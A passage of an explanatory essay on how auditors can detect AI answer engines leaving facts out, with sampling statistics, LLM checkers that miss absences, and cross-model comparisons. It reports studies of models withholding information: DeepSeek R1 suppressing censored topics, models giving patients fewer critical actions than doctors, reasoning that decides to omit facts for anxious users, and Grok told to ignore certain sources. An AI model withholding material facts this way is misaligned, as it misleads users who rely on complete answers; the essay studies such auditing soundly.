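An auditor checking for the leak would need far fewer. If the leak is missing from 100 independent answers to one question, the auditor can be 95% confident that the engine mentions it less than about 3% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. The auditor can then ask, "Was there a chemical leak near Arden Falls on Tuesday?" If the engine describes the leak and cites the newspaper, it can retrieve the story, so a block on its crawler doesn't explain the omission. But the omission may still be innocent, because the original question may have led to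 different searches.

Feeds are harder to test because each one depends on what the user has watched and liked. Test accounts have to build a history, and platforms may mistake them for a propaganda campaign. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that TikTok banned five of the researchers' accounts towards the end of their audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit. A feed that is the same for everybody avoids this problem. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) followed Reddit's r/popular feed for 11 months without any test accounts.

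However, automated questions don't always get the same response as questions from people. Nozzle, a company that tracks search rankings, collected 17.8 million Google results pages between 13 September and 9 October. On 8.0% of them, most of the usual sites were missing but returned on a later check, compared with 0.17% in the preceding weeks. Search Engine Journal's *Rank Tracker Data, ChatGPT Tags & AI Search Links* reports that Nozzle attributes this to Google's defences against AI companies that copy its results. Nozzle examined ordinary search results, but if Google treated automated requests for AI Overviews the same way, an auditor could record omissions that no human user had seen.

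The type of account also matters. In August and September, ChatGPT searched the web for only 14.4% of the 66.6 million free, logged-out responses that Ahrefs collected. It tends to search more for paying users. An auditor who tests without logging in might find the leak missing because ChatGPT didn't search the web, while a subscriber's answer includes it.

Repeating the question also creates the problem Ibrahim and Girmay found in feed audits. An auditor who asks 20 questions 50 times each has 1,000 answers but only 20 questions. The auditor can measure precisely how an engine handles those questions, but learns much less about how it treats chemical accidents in general.

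Results also go out of date quickly. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's model on 23 May 2026, citations in German-language answers shifted by 47% within 48 hours, according to the search-data company SISTRIX (2026). Google started a major update to its search rankings on 10 November and changed the model behind AI Mode on 12 November. An auditor who found the leak before those dates but not after couldn't easily tell which change was responsible.

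### What record remains

Social media posts usually show a date and a view count. Even a week later, an auditor could see that the newspaper's post about the leak got 200 views when its posts usually get 5,000. That wouldn't prove demotion, but it would be a reason to investigate. The auditor would find it much harder to recover what any one person's feed looked like on Wednesday, unless the platform or the user kept a copy.

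A reader normally has no record of an AI Overview once she closes the page, and the same search may produce a different one next time. But ChatGPT saves conversations for logged-in users by default, so the resident could later show exactly what it told her about the water. Companies such as Meltwater also collect answers in bulk, but they mostly choose questions that interest marketers, so they are unlikely to have asked about Arden Falls that night.

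An omission is even harder to detect once it has been corrected. Suppose the national papers pick up the leak on Friday and every engine includes it by Saturday. An auditor who starts on Monday will get complete answers, although residents got incomplete ones during the two days when the information mattered most. Operators may have logs of the earlier answers, but outsiders normally can't see them.

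### The reader, the newspaper and the auditor

For the resident, omission is probably harder to discover than demotion, because social media gives her more chances to see the story. She may open her feed several times a day, and a neighbour who shares the story can put it back in front of her, but she may ask a chatbot about the water only once. People can still miss demotion. Rezk and colleagues ran workshops in which 21 people examined search rankings, including one that the researchers had manipulated. Participants trusted the more convincing ranking system and became less critical, and manipulations went undetected even though everyone had come to audit the results. No experiment seems to have compared omission and demotion directly.

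The newspaper can notice lost citations, though less precisely than lost views on a post, and in both cases it will find the drop easier to notice than to explain. Unlike the resident, it can also ask the chatbot about a leak it already knows happened. At least in the EU, its legal position is weaker than that of someone whose post a platform restricts, because nobody has to tell it why it was left out.

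For a professional auditor, which is harder to detect depends on whether they already know about the leak. If they do, they can probably demonstrate its omission from an answer in an afternoon, while a feed audit might take weeks and lose half its test accounts. If they don't, demotion in a feed is easier to detect. Ibrahim and Girmay collected their accounts' recent posts first and sorted them by topic afterwards, so they didn't have to guess in advance which posts TikTok might have suppressed. Someone auditing answers has to list the expected facts first, and will miss the omission of any fact that isn't on the list.

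## Why do automatic checks miss what is absent?

Even with a good fact list, checking ten thousand answers by hand is impractical, so large audits use a language model as the checker. Xu and colleagues used one to check the claims in Google's AI Overviews. A model suits that job because it can quote each claim and look for support in the cited pages. If an Overview never mentions the leak at Arden Falls, the checker has no sentence to quote. It would have to go through the sources fact by fact and look for each one in the answer, and a prompt like "is anything important missing?" doesn't include that instruction.

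### Finding a deleted line

Finding an omission should be easiest when the checker has both the complete text and the shortened one. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models an original text and a copy missing about a tenth of its lines, and asked them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 tests used poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. Scores ran from 0 to 100 and were lower when a model failed to name missing lines or named lines wrongly.

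The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, averaged 71.2, and the weakest averaged 14.7. None scored above 40 on the code, although a simple program that compares two files would get everything right. The researchers then gave three of the models texts with lines from Harry Potter added, instead of texts with lines removed. All three scored about 99.5 on the poems with added lines, compared with 73.5, 32.8 and 30.2 on the poems with missing lines.

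Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism through which a language model uses the text it is given. Each word in the text has a "key", a set of numbers that represents the word in its context. As the model writes, it computes a "query", compares it with all the keys and takes most of its information from the words whose keys match best. A query can match the keys of a line about Harry Potter in the middle of a poem, but a deleted line leaves no keys in the shortened copy to match. To detect the deletion, the model has to look for each line of the original in the copy and register that one is missing.

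To test this explanation, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The three models' average scores rose by 42%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 66.9 to 83.3. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a marker would also help a person by showing where to look. Markers don't help an auditor, who would need to know where the gap was before marking it.

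### Do newer models do better?

All 14 models tested are now old, and in June 2026 the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed only their scores. Even a high score from a current model might not mean much, because a model that can run code could write the file-comparison program. Fu and colleagues say that solving their test wouldn't show that a model can handle subtler omissions.

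Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on newer models in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They gave models a list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", and asked them either to judge each word separately or to list all the words that fitted. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 out of 1 at judging and 0.67 at listing. With reasoning on, it scored 0.98 at both, presumably because it could work through the words one at a time before answering.

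Reasoning helped less reliably when no simple rule defined the complete set. Chen and colleagues also asked models to write software tests that would accept every correct solution to a programming problem. Reasoning cut the gap between judging and writing from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8, but GPT-5.1 did not improve. No simple rule picks out the facts a resident of Arden Falls needs to know about her water, so an auditor who asks a model to write the fact list may get an incomplete one, and a second model may not notice what is missing. When Chen and colleagues had models review lists with planted mistakes, the reviewers caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

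### Eight checkers and 500 pairs of clinical notes

The most thorough test of automatic checkers comes from medicine, where AI "scribes" listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of notes, each pairing a complete note with a copy containing one planted error. Of the 495 pairs used in the main evaluation, 293 had a copy that lacked a fact and 202 had a copy with an added or altered one.

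The checker read the transcript of the consultation and one note at a time. Fox and colleagues tried eight designs, which combined three choices:

- whether to look only for unsupported statements or for missing information as well
- whether to answer yes or no or give a score from 0 to 10
- whether to ask once or combine eight attempts

They then calculated how often a checker rated the flawed note below the complete version of the same note, counting a tie as half. A checker that guessed would score 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

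In real use, the checker has to decide whether to flag a single note without a complete version to compare it with. The design that was best at comparing pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A yes-or-no version flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of the complete ones.

The usual remedies did little. One checker, which Fox and colleagues' company uses commercially, had an instruction that omissions are not errors, but deleting it didn't help. Telling the checker to report omissions raised its catch rate from 13.1% to 25.6%, but it still flagged 12.1% of complete notes. Combining eight attempts improved the paired score by only 0.036 on average. A program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better produced gains, but they disappeared on new notes.

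The choice of model made more difference than the choice of design. With a plain prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 19.9% of notes with an omission and flagged 2.1% of complete ones. None of the eight designs matched that combination on the main model, which is from the GPT family. Gemini still did far better on added or altered facts, with a paired score of 0.96 compared with 0.68 for omissions.

Unlike automatic checks, people may catch omissions about as well as they catch factual errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions, and about the same share of factual errors. The task was different, so the comparison is rough.

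### Listing the facts first

Replacing the open question with many narrow ones did help. In Fox and colleagues' method, a model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades how serious each omission would be. A checker then decides whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing. For Arden Falls, "is anything missing?" would become "does the answer mention that solvent reached the river?"

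The prompt-rewriting program had produced much the same procedure. One of its prompts told the model, in a single request, to list the facts and then check them. This prompt failed under the original settings, which left the model no room to reason, but worked once the researchers gave it more room.

| Checker | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs at comparing pairs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
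| Separate fact list | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods did better on critical omissions. The separate list caught 39.7% of them, and the single prompt caught 58.9%. The single prompt also cost about a tenth as much per note, but it returned only a score, while the separate list showed which fact was missing.

When the researchers gave an ordinary checker the list but still asked for one overall score, they got only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from requiring a verdict on each fact. Averaging the verdicts afterwards also lost much of the benefit, because a note missing one of 38 facts still contains 97% of them. Complete notes averaged 95.3% on this measure, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%.

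One objection is that Fox and colleagues built their test by listing facts from transcripts, so a checker that does the same has an advantage. They reply that a simpler fact-by-fact checker with entirely different prompts discriminated about as well. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the fact-list method and the best ordinary checker disagreed, without knowing which method had given which verdict, and agreed with the fact-list method every time. However, the physician was a co-author, and the team builds evaluation tools commercially.

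Both methods almost always missed omissions where a fact was absent from its proper place but restated elsewhere in the note. For example, an examination result might be missing from the examination section while the diagnosis still referred to it. Of the 57 omissions of this kind, the separate list caught none and the single prompt caught four. Such omissions should matter less in a short AI answer, where the reader will probably see the second mention.

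Partly covered facts could matter more than omitted ones. *Beyond Omission* (2026) compared answers in Bengali and English on 157 tasks and found no clear difference in how often they omitted critical content. But two of the three models covered the required points clearly less well in Bengali, for instance by giving a safeguard without its condition. A check for "advice on drinking the water" could pass an answer that told Arden Falls residents to boil their water but didn't tell them that boiling won't remove the solvent.

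### What a flag is worth

Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 answers, 100 of which have an omission, and the checkers perform as they did on the clinical notes. The method with a separate fact list would correctly flag about 25 answers (24.6% of 100) and wrongly flag about 24 (2.7% of 900), so about half of its flags would be right. It would miss about 75 omissions. The single prompt would correctly flag about 37 answers and wrongly flag about 56, so about 40% of its flags would be right, and it would miss about 63 omissions.

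If only 10 of the 1,000 answers had an omission, the separate list would correctly flag two or three and wrongly flag about 27. Someone would have to read all the flagged answers to find out which were which.

An auditor who only wants to know how common omissions are can correct for these errors without reading every answer:

share with an omission = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

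In the first example, the separate list flags 4.89% of answers, and (0.0489 − 0.027) / (0.246 − 0.027) gives the correct 10%.

The correction works only if the auditor knows the checker's error rates for the kind of text being checked. Fox and colleagues also ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The separate list flagged 51.7% of the notes with a known omission and 22.4% of those that an earlier review had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some flags on cleared notes may be real omissions that the review missed. If the separate list had the same error rates on the answers in the example as on the commercial notes, it would flag 25.3% of those answers. An auditor who corrected that figure using the old error rates would calculate that 103% of the answers had an omission.

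### Why news is harder than a consultation

The transcript of a consultation contains everything the doctor and patient said, and models can list its facts well. Fox and colleagues tested their extraction step on consultations they had written themselves, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed. That count excludes three of the 30 consultations, whose lists had failed a quality check. The news has no such complete record. The closest substitute is the set of pages that an answer engine retrieved, if the auditor can get it. A checker could list the facts in those pages and look for each one in the answer, but it would still miss a leak that none of the pages mentioned.

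Most facts in the retrieved pages don't belong in the answer. The simpler fact-by-fact checker in Fox and colleagues' study listed about 62 facts per consultation, without removing the unimportant ones, and flagged 98.7% of complete notes as incomplete. A short AI Overview drawn from several web pages leaves out far more than a clinical note does, so somebody has to decide which facts matter. Doctors broadly agree that a note should record a drug allergy, but two models that graded the importance of clinical details without written criteria agreed barely more than chance. Agreement was much better in a later test with written criteria, but nobody seems to have written and tested such criteria for AI answers about the news.

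In *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to use other news coverage as a substitute for the transcript. Their system, OmiGraph, takes a news item or social media post and finds the most similar articles from the preceding days, for example the last three. A language model compares passages from these articles with the item and suggests what the item left out and why. These suggestions then help the system classify the item as real news or misinformation. On English and Chinese data, adding OmiGraph to existing detectors improved their accuracy by an average of about five percentage points.

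That result doesn't show how many omissions OmiGraph finds, because Wang and colleagues scored only the final label. In one test on the English data, they had a language model generate the missing context instead of looking it up in other articles. This kept about three-quarters of the improvement, so much of the benefit may not depend on finding facts that the item left out. The motives OmiGraph suggests are also guesses. In one example, its explanation was that a post about Chicago's immigration policy had left out a quote from the mayor "to obscure the context", but the author may never have seen the quote.

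The method would also have trouble with the leak, because it searches for articles similar to the text it is checking. An answer about water hardness might lead it to more articles about water hardness. An auditor who has neither a transcript nor a fact list could instead use the claims that several answer engines agree on as the list.

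## What can comparing answers catch?

Suppose the Arden Falls resident's question goes to five answer engines, and four of the answers include the leak. An auditor who compares all five will see that one omits it, even without already knowing about the leak. This is the advantage of a comparative-output audit, which looks for information that some answers contain and others lack. The answers can come from different systems, or from one system on different dates, in different languages or in reply to different wordings. An auditor can also compare an answer with other material, such as the pages it draws on.

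| What the auditor compares | What a difference can reveal | Harmless causes to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Different systems | One system leaves out what others include | Shorter answers, different sources |
| One system in several languages | Some groups of readers get less than others | Weaker command of a language |
| One system on several dates | Something has changed | A new model, or new facts |
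| Different wordings of a request | The system has the fact but doesn't always give it | The wordings ask for slightly different things |
| An open and a named question | The system has the fact but doesn't volunteer it | The fact matters less to the open question |
| An answer and its retrieved pages | The fact got lost in the writing | Most facts in the pages don't belong |
| Visible reasoning and the final answer | The fact got lost at the last step | Paraphrase |
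| An answer and an independent fact list | Facts that every system leaves out | A list that people could dispute |

### Agreement between models as the standard

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel. The Ghent University team used a single request, "Tell me about" followed by a name, for each of 2,371 political figures, including politicians, diplomats, activists and soldiers. They put the request to each model in every official UN language it supported, out of six, which gave 156,486 answers. They tested Google's Gemini twice, once with its adjustable safety filters off and once with the default filters.

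A language model compared each answer with the person's Wikipedia summary. It marked 3.3% of the answers as refusals and 8.8% as being about somebody else. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often about people born in China than about others, and the two Russian models refused most about people born in Russia. Gemini with its default filters refused most about people from the United States and other developed countries. The checker mislabeled some answers as refusals, including one in which Gemini was asked about Michael Collins and replied that two well-known men had that name, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut.

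To find silent omissions, the researchers used agreement between the models as the standard for what each description should contain. Another model checked every description against three lists: crimes under international law, human rights, and the UN's development goals. For each item, it recorded whether the description presented the person as advancing it, harming it, both or neither. If at least 80% of the models with a valid description made the same accusation, such as that Stalin committed genocide, the researchers counted its absence from another model's description as a silent omission. They applied the same rule to praise.

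By this measure, GPT-4o left out at least one agreed crime for 9% of the 310 people in the "other developed countries" group about whom the models agreed. Claude, YandexGPT and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan tended to leave out more than the other models. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss people born in China but often left out something the other models mentioned about them, so a count of refusals would have made it look unusually open.

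The evidence on China is very limited, however. The models reached 80% agreement on a crime for only 9 of the 57 people born there, so each person changes a model's omission rate by 11 percentage points. A model with no omissions among those nine could still have a true omission rate as high as 28%, since 0.72⁹ is about 0.05. The 57 may also include both officials and their opponents, whom models might accuse or praise for different reasons.

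The 80% rule can also hide the pattern the audit was meant to find. When all 14 models give a valid answer, 80% means at least 12 of them. If the three Chinese models all left out an accusation that the other 11 made, agreement would be only 79%, and the audit would count no omission. Noels and colleagues note that the method may also err in the other direction, overstating what non-Western models leave out, because most of the panel is Western.

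### Short answers leave out more

The three models with high omission rates also wrote the shortest answers. Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT averaged between 1,011 and 1,155 tokens (the pieces of text that models process), while the other models whose lengths the paper gives all averaged at least 1,687. Noels and colleagues didn't adjust for length, so their ranking may partly reflect how long each model's answers were.

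A more recent experiment suggests length can explain most of such a gap. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, gave five models 100 everyday questions, each with two or three critical items that a good answer should contain, and varied only the notes the assistant had stored about the user. Adding a line such as "Prefers short, simple answers" made models miss a critical item 14 percentage points more often on average. Among answers of the same length, the difference was only 3 points.

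Some short answers still included the warning. One user with an attached garage asked where to put a petrol generator out of the rain. With the user's preference for brevity saved, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cut its answer from 333 words to 23 but still included the instruction to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house. Across all 100 questions, though, the share of its answers that missed a critical item rose from 16% to 64%.

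Whether to adjust for length depends on what the auditor wants to know. Auditors looking for suppression should compare answers of equal length, perhaps by asking every system for 200 words. If they want to know what readers miss, they shouldn't adjust, because a resident who doesn't hear about the leak is no better off if her engine omitted it because it writes short answers.

### Other systems or earlier dates

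Two engines can use different pages and still cover much of the same material. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) cites a comparison of 11,500 queries by Grossman and colleagues, in which the overlap between the sources of Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini averaged less than 0.2 on a scale where 1 means identical. But *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that ordinary results and AI engines covered similar shares of the main concepts for a query, averaging between 71% and 78%. An auditor who treated every missing source as a missing fact would therefore raise many false alarms.

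The averages obscure a gap in coverage on the queries where the engines agreed least. On those queries, ordinary results covered 67% of the concepts, AI Overviews 55% and a GPT model with a search tool 48%. An auditor with a limited budget would do well to start with queries like these.

Sometimes a system's own past answers make a better baseline than its competitors' answers. In the weeks before the 2026 midterms, *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score presidential actions repeatedly. After 25 days, the scores from Gemini and three Claude set-ups had moved by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points, but on any one day they differed from other models' scores by 0.67 to 0.88. These scores are judgments, not lists of facts, so they are only a rough guide. If factual answers vary similarly, a change within one system will be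 easier to detect than a difference between two.

Comparing answers over time requires someone to have saved the earlier ones. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) archived answers from 12 models to more than 12,000 questions over more than 100 days. An archive can show that answers have stopped mentioning a candidate's conviction, but it can't show that they are omitting a chemical leak on its first evening, because no earlier answer could have mentioned it.

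### One system, asked differently

Rewording a question can show that a system has a fact it leaves out unless asked more directly. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models with 19 descriptions of people's mental health or circumstances. Each description appeared in three voices, a clinician's, a relative's and the person's own, followed by an open question ("What would you recommend for me?") or a narrower one, such as whether there were any medications the model would recommend.

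Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. Answers recommended it 18% of the time when a patient asked the open question, 79% when the patient asked about medication, and 92% when a clinician asked the open question. Of the 41 models, 25 recommended the drug in all three answers to the clinician and in none of the three to the patient. The patient's question about medication named only a type of treatment, so naming the drug itself might have widened the gap between the patient's two questions.

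These figures show that the models had the information, but not that their answers to patients were wrong. The clinician's version always named the diagnosis, whereas most of the versions for patients and relatives only described symptoms. The drug is a stimulant with serious risks for people with bulimia or anorexia, who may describe their eating in similar terms. Open answers also leave out some options for good reason, because narrow questions brought out worse suggestions. The researchers had 29 of the models rate how suitable each possible treatment was as a first choice. Of the 777 options that models commonly recommended in reply to narrow questions, 136 had a negative average rating, compared with 8 of 239 for the open question.

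*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) compared 22 pairs of questions that described much the same clinical problem, once as a patient and once as a doctor. In one pair, the patient had ten days' supply left of the sedative alprazolam, which is dangerous to stop suddenly, and couldn't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a tapering schedule in all five graded answers, but gave a psychiatrist one in all five. Across the models, answers to patients included 13.1 percentage points fewer of the critical actions that conflicted with safety training than answers to doctors did. The other critical actions showed no clear difference, which suggests that the models were withholding particular material from patients, not just writing them worse answers.

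The paired questions differed in tone and some clinical details as well as in who was asking, and in 14 of the 22 pairs the reference answer differed too. GPT-5.2 returned no text for a third of the doctors' questions, which made it appear to withhold more from doctors than from patients. Nearly all of these blank replies had hit the test's length limit. With the blanks excluded, GPT-5.2 withheld more from patients, as the other models did.

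Comparisons between languages can mislead if the auditor counts only missing items. *Beyond Omission* includes a question about files that suddenly have strange extensions and won't open. One model's English answer said to disconnect the computer from the internet and leave the files alone. Its Bengali answer omitted the first step and replaced the second with advice to run a system restore, which can destroy evidence of the attack. Only the missing step counts as an omission. Across the study, the share of tasks the models answered in full was 9.3 percentage points lower in Bengali, a gap that a count of omissions would not have shown.

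### Reasoning that doesn't reach the answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets an auditor compare the reasoning with the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara did this with DeepSeek's R1 model in February and March 2025 for *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). They took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had censored and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each as a social issue in China.

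R1 refused 12 of the 646 topics (1.9%), four with the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight with a blank reply. For another 72 topics (11.1%), words from the topic appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. These 72 topics mostly concerned criticism of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action. Topics about the legal system, politics and history had the highest rates of suppression.

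As a control, Qiu and colleagues used 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal, and found no suppression. That is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true rate for the control topics were also 11.1%, all 20 would still come through clean about one time in ten (0.889²⁰ is 0.095). A finer measure makes the case better. The researchers calculated

relevance score = (topic words in the answer / topic words in the reasoning) × 100,

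and the scores were lower for the sensitive topics than for the controls, by more than chance would readily explain. The controls were all foreign, so R1 might simply treat Chinese subjects differently. But 37 of the Chinese topics, on technology and the environment, also showed no refusals or missing topic words.

Matching words is a crude test because it would fail an answer that discusses a protest as "the events of that week" and pass one that names the protest but leaves out the arrests. The 11.1% could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of missing information.

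The team also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's output as the expected answer. R1's actual answers often lacked words that V3 used, including "government" and "transparency", but also "comment", "objective" and "improve". V3 might well have used the last three if it mistook the reasoning for an essay to review, so this test is harder to interpret than the first.

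A model's reasoning can also show why it left something out. When the stored notes described the user as anxious, Cahyono found that 61% to 78% of DeepSeek's reasoning texts included a decision to omit specific information because of the user, compared with 1% when the notes didn't describe the user that way. For GPT-6 Luna, the figure was about 1% even with the anxious notes. But DeepSeek showed its full reasoning and GPT-6 Luna showed only a summary, so an auditor can't conclude much when a model's visible reasoning contains no such decision.

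### Deciding whether an omission matters

A comparison produces a list of differences, and most of them will be trivial. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, propose a test for one particular omission, the failure to disclose that a source has a stake in the subject. An answer might recommend a product on the strength of a review by somebody whom the seller pays. The test has four conditions:

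- **Relationship:** there is evidence of a tie between the source and the subject of the question.
- **Adoption:** the answer takes over the source's claim.
- **Materiality:** the tie affects how a reader should interpret the claim.
- **No disclosure:** the answer doesn't adequately mention the tie.

If I, A, M and D stand for relationship, adoption, materiality and disclosure, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no, then

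omission = I × A × M × (1 − D).

The result is 1, meaning an omission, only if all four conditions hold. If the auditor can't establish whether one of them holds, the case stays unresolved. This stops an auditor from treating a lack of evidence about a tie as proof that the source is independent. Each condition can hold, fail or be unknown, so there are 81 combinations, of which one is an omission, 15 are not and 65 are unresolved. A looser rule that cleared an answer whenever any condition failed, even if others were unknown, would settle 66 of the 81.

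Zhou and colleagues tested only whether their program applied the rule correctly to made-up records. They haven't tried it on real answers or shown that two people would agree on what is material.

With some changes, the test also works for a missing fact. In Arden Falls, an auditor would ask whether (1) reports of the leak were available when the engine answered, (2) the answer made a claim the leak bears on, (3) knowing about the leak would change what the reader does, and (4) the answer left out both the leak and any warning that it didn't cover recent events. "The tap water is safe to drink", written on Wednesday evening, would probably meet all four conditions. The same sentence written on Tuesday, before any outlet had reported the leak, would fail the first. An answer that gave only the water's hardness would fail the second.

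Materiality is the hardest condition to judge, and researchers have looked for ways to measure it. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares what a reader would conclude from a news preview with what the full article supports. Kim and colleagues, whom Cahyono cites, call a fact critical if removing it changes the decision of a model that plays the reader. When Cahyono had GPT-6 Luna play the user and make a plan from each answer, the rate of harmful or uninformed plans was nearly the same whether or not the stored notes had led to omissions. He suggests that a capable reader fills the gaps from its own knowledge. A model can supply the general fact that generators give off carbon monoxide, but not the news that a tank leaked last night, so this test might work better for news than for safety advice.

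Writing an independent fact list means deciding what matters before anyone has seen an answer. The lists used in *Beyond Omission* contain 743 required items, 348 of which are marked critical because leaving out any one could cause harm or defeat the purpose of the task. Someone who knows the subject still has to check such lists, because models reviewing a list often fail to notice what is missing from it, as Chen and colleagues found.

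### How many answers an audit needs

Because answers vary from run to run, an auditor has to show that a difference is larger than chance would produce. Suppose an engine has been mentioning the leak in 80% of its answers to a certain question, and the auditor suspects that the share has fallen. The number of answers needed from before the change, and again from after it, is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

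where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of mention. The value of z₁ depends on how many false alarms the auditor will accept, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of z₂ depends on how often the audit should catch a real change, and is 0.84 for 80% of the time. For a fall from 80% to 60%,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.20² = 78.4,

so the auditor needs 79 answers from each period. A fall to 75% is a quarter of the size and takes about 1,090, nearly 14 times as many, because the formula squares the difference.

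An auditor who doesn't know in advance which fact might disappear has to test many. At the 5% level, testing 1,000 facts that haven't changed would produce about 50 false alarms. To limit these, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each fact is then tested at the 0.005% level, which raises z₁ to 4.06.

| Fall in mentions | Answers per period, one fact | Answers per period, 1,000 facts |
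|---|---|---|
| 80% to 40% | 20 | 60 |
| 80% to 60% | 79 | 240 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 3,330 |

Looking for 1,000 facts therefore takes only about three times as many answers as looking for one, provided the same answers can be used for all of them. If each fact needs its own question, finding a fall from 80% to 60% takes 480,000 answers for all 1,000 over the two periods. That is a lot for a university but a small part of the 12.7 million that Meltwater analysed in October. The figures also assume that the checker makes no mistakes, but real checkers make many.

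### Repeats and new questions

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. As with the hourly snapshots in the TikTok audit, repeats of one question don't meet that assumption unless the auditor wants to know about that question alone. If "Is the tap water in Arden Falls safe?" triggers a search for hardness tables once, it will tend to do so every time, while "Can I give the baby tap water?" may not. An auditor can calculate how much relying on repeats weakens the evidence.

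Suppose that, averaged over all the questions residents might ask, an engine mentions the leak 60% of the time, but that the rate varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With k questions and N answers in total, the margin of error on the average is about

1.96 × √(0.09/k + 0.15/N).

Here 0.09 is the variance between questions (0.3²), and 0.15 is the rest of the total variance of 0.24. An auditor who collects 1,000 answers by asking 20 questions 50 times each gets a margin of error of about 13 points. Asking 200 questions five times each cuts it to 5 points, and asking 1,000 questions once each cuts it to 3. With the original 20 questions, even a million repeats would leave the margin at about 13 points.

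The remedy is to average the repeated answers to each question, then treat the questions as the sample. Cahyono did this with his 100 scenarios. *Beyond Omission* computes its intervals by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's results for all languages and models together. Asking the same questions before and after a suspected change also helps, because the earlier answers to each question serve as its baseline.

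Audits of this kind are good at catching large, lasting omissions by a single system, on topics that somebody thought to list. If a company told its engine to ignore every report of the leak, mentions would fall from 80% of answers to zero. An engine that still mentioned the leak 80% of the time would leave it out of five answers in a row only about once in 3,000 tries (0.2⁵), and the auditor could also compare the answers with those of a rival engine that still reported it. If the omission lasted for weeks, the auditor would have time to vary the wording and test again on fresh answers. A rule like the one that told Grok to ignore sources about Musk and Trump is a good target, because it affects one system and concerns people any auditor would think to ask about. Audits are less suited to the leak in Arden Falls, because residents need to hear about it within a day or two and the town is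 unlikely to be on anybody's list.

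## What does comparison miss, and what access would reveal it?

Suppose an auditor puts the resident's question to ten answer engines and applies the 80% rule from the audit of political figures. If one engine omits the leak, the audit flags that engine. If three omit it, only 70% mention it, so the audit flags none of them.

Lowering the threshold to 50% would let the audit flag the leak's omission even if five of the ten engines left it out, but it would also flag answers for lacking facts that half the engines had reasonably omitted. No threshold would catch the omission if all ten engines left out the leak.

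### Engines can fail together

If engines failed independently, they would almost never all miss the same fact. If each of ten engines omitted the leak 20% of the time, all ten would omit it together about once in ten million tries (0.2¹⁰). However, three or more would omit it in 32% of tries, and three omissions are enough to defeat the 80% rule.

Now suppose that all engines use the same search index, which lacks the local reports 20% of the time, and that all ten mention the leak whenever the reports are there. Each engine still omits the leak 20% of the time, so a test of any single engine would give the same result as before, but all ten now omit it in the same cases.

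Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. With four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. The paper found that errors were correlated, and substantially more so among accurate models and among models that shared a developer or a base architecture. An auditor would naturally want to compare the best engines, but their errors may be the most alike. AI Overviews and the Gemini app, both from Google, shouldn't count as two independent checks either.

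This is only indirect evidence about omissions, because choosing a wrong option isn't the same as leaving out a fact. The paper also acknowledges that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, so accurate models may favour those without sharing any deeper flaw. Engines cite quite different websites, which should make some of their omissions independent. But if only three small outlets have reported a leak, engines that cite different websites could still easily miss all three.

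One likely cause of shared omissions is overlapping training data, which leads models to cover much the same points in an answer about tap water. Developers also train models on other models' outputs, which can pass on the same omissions.

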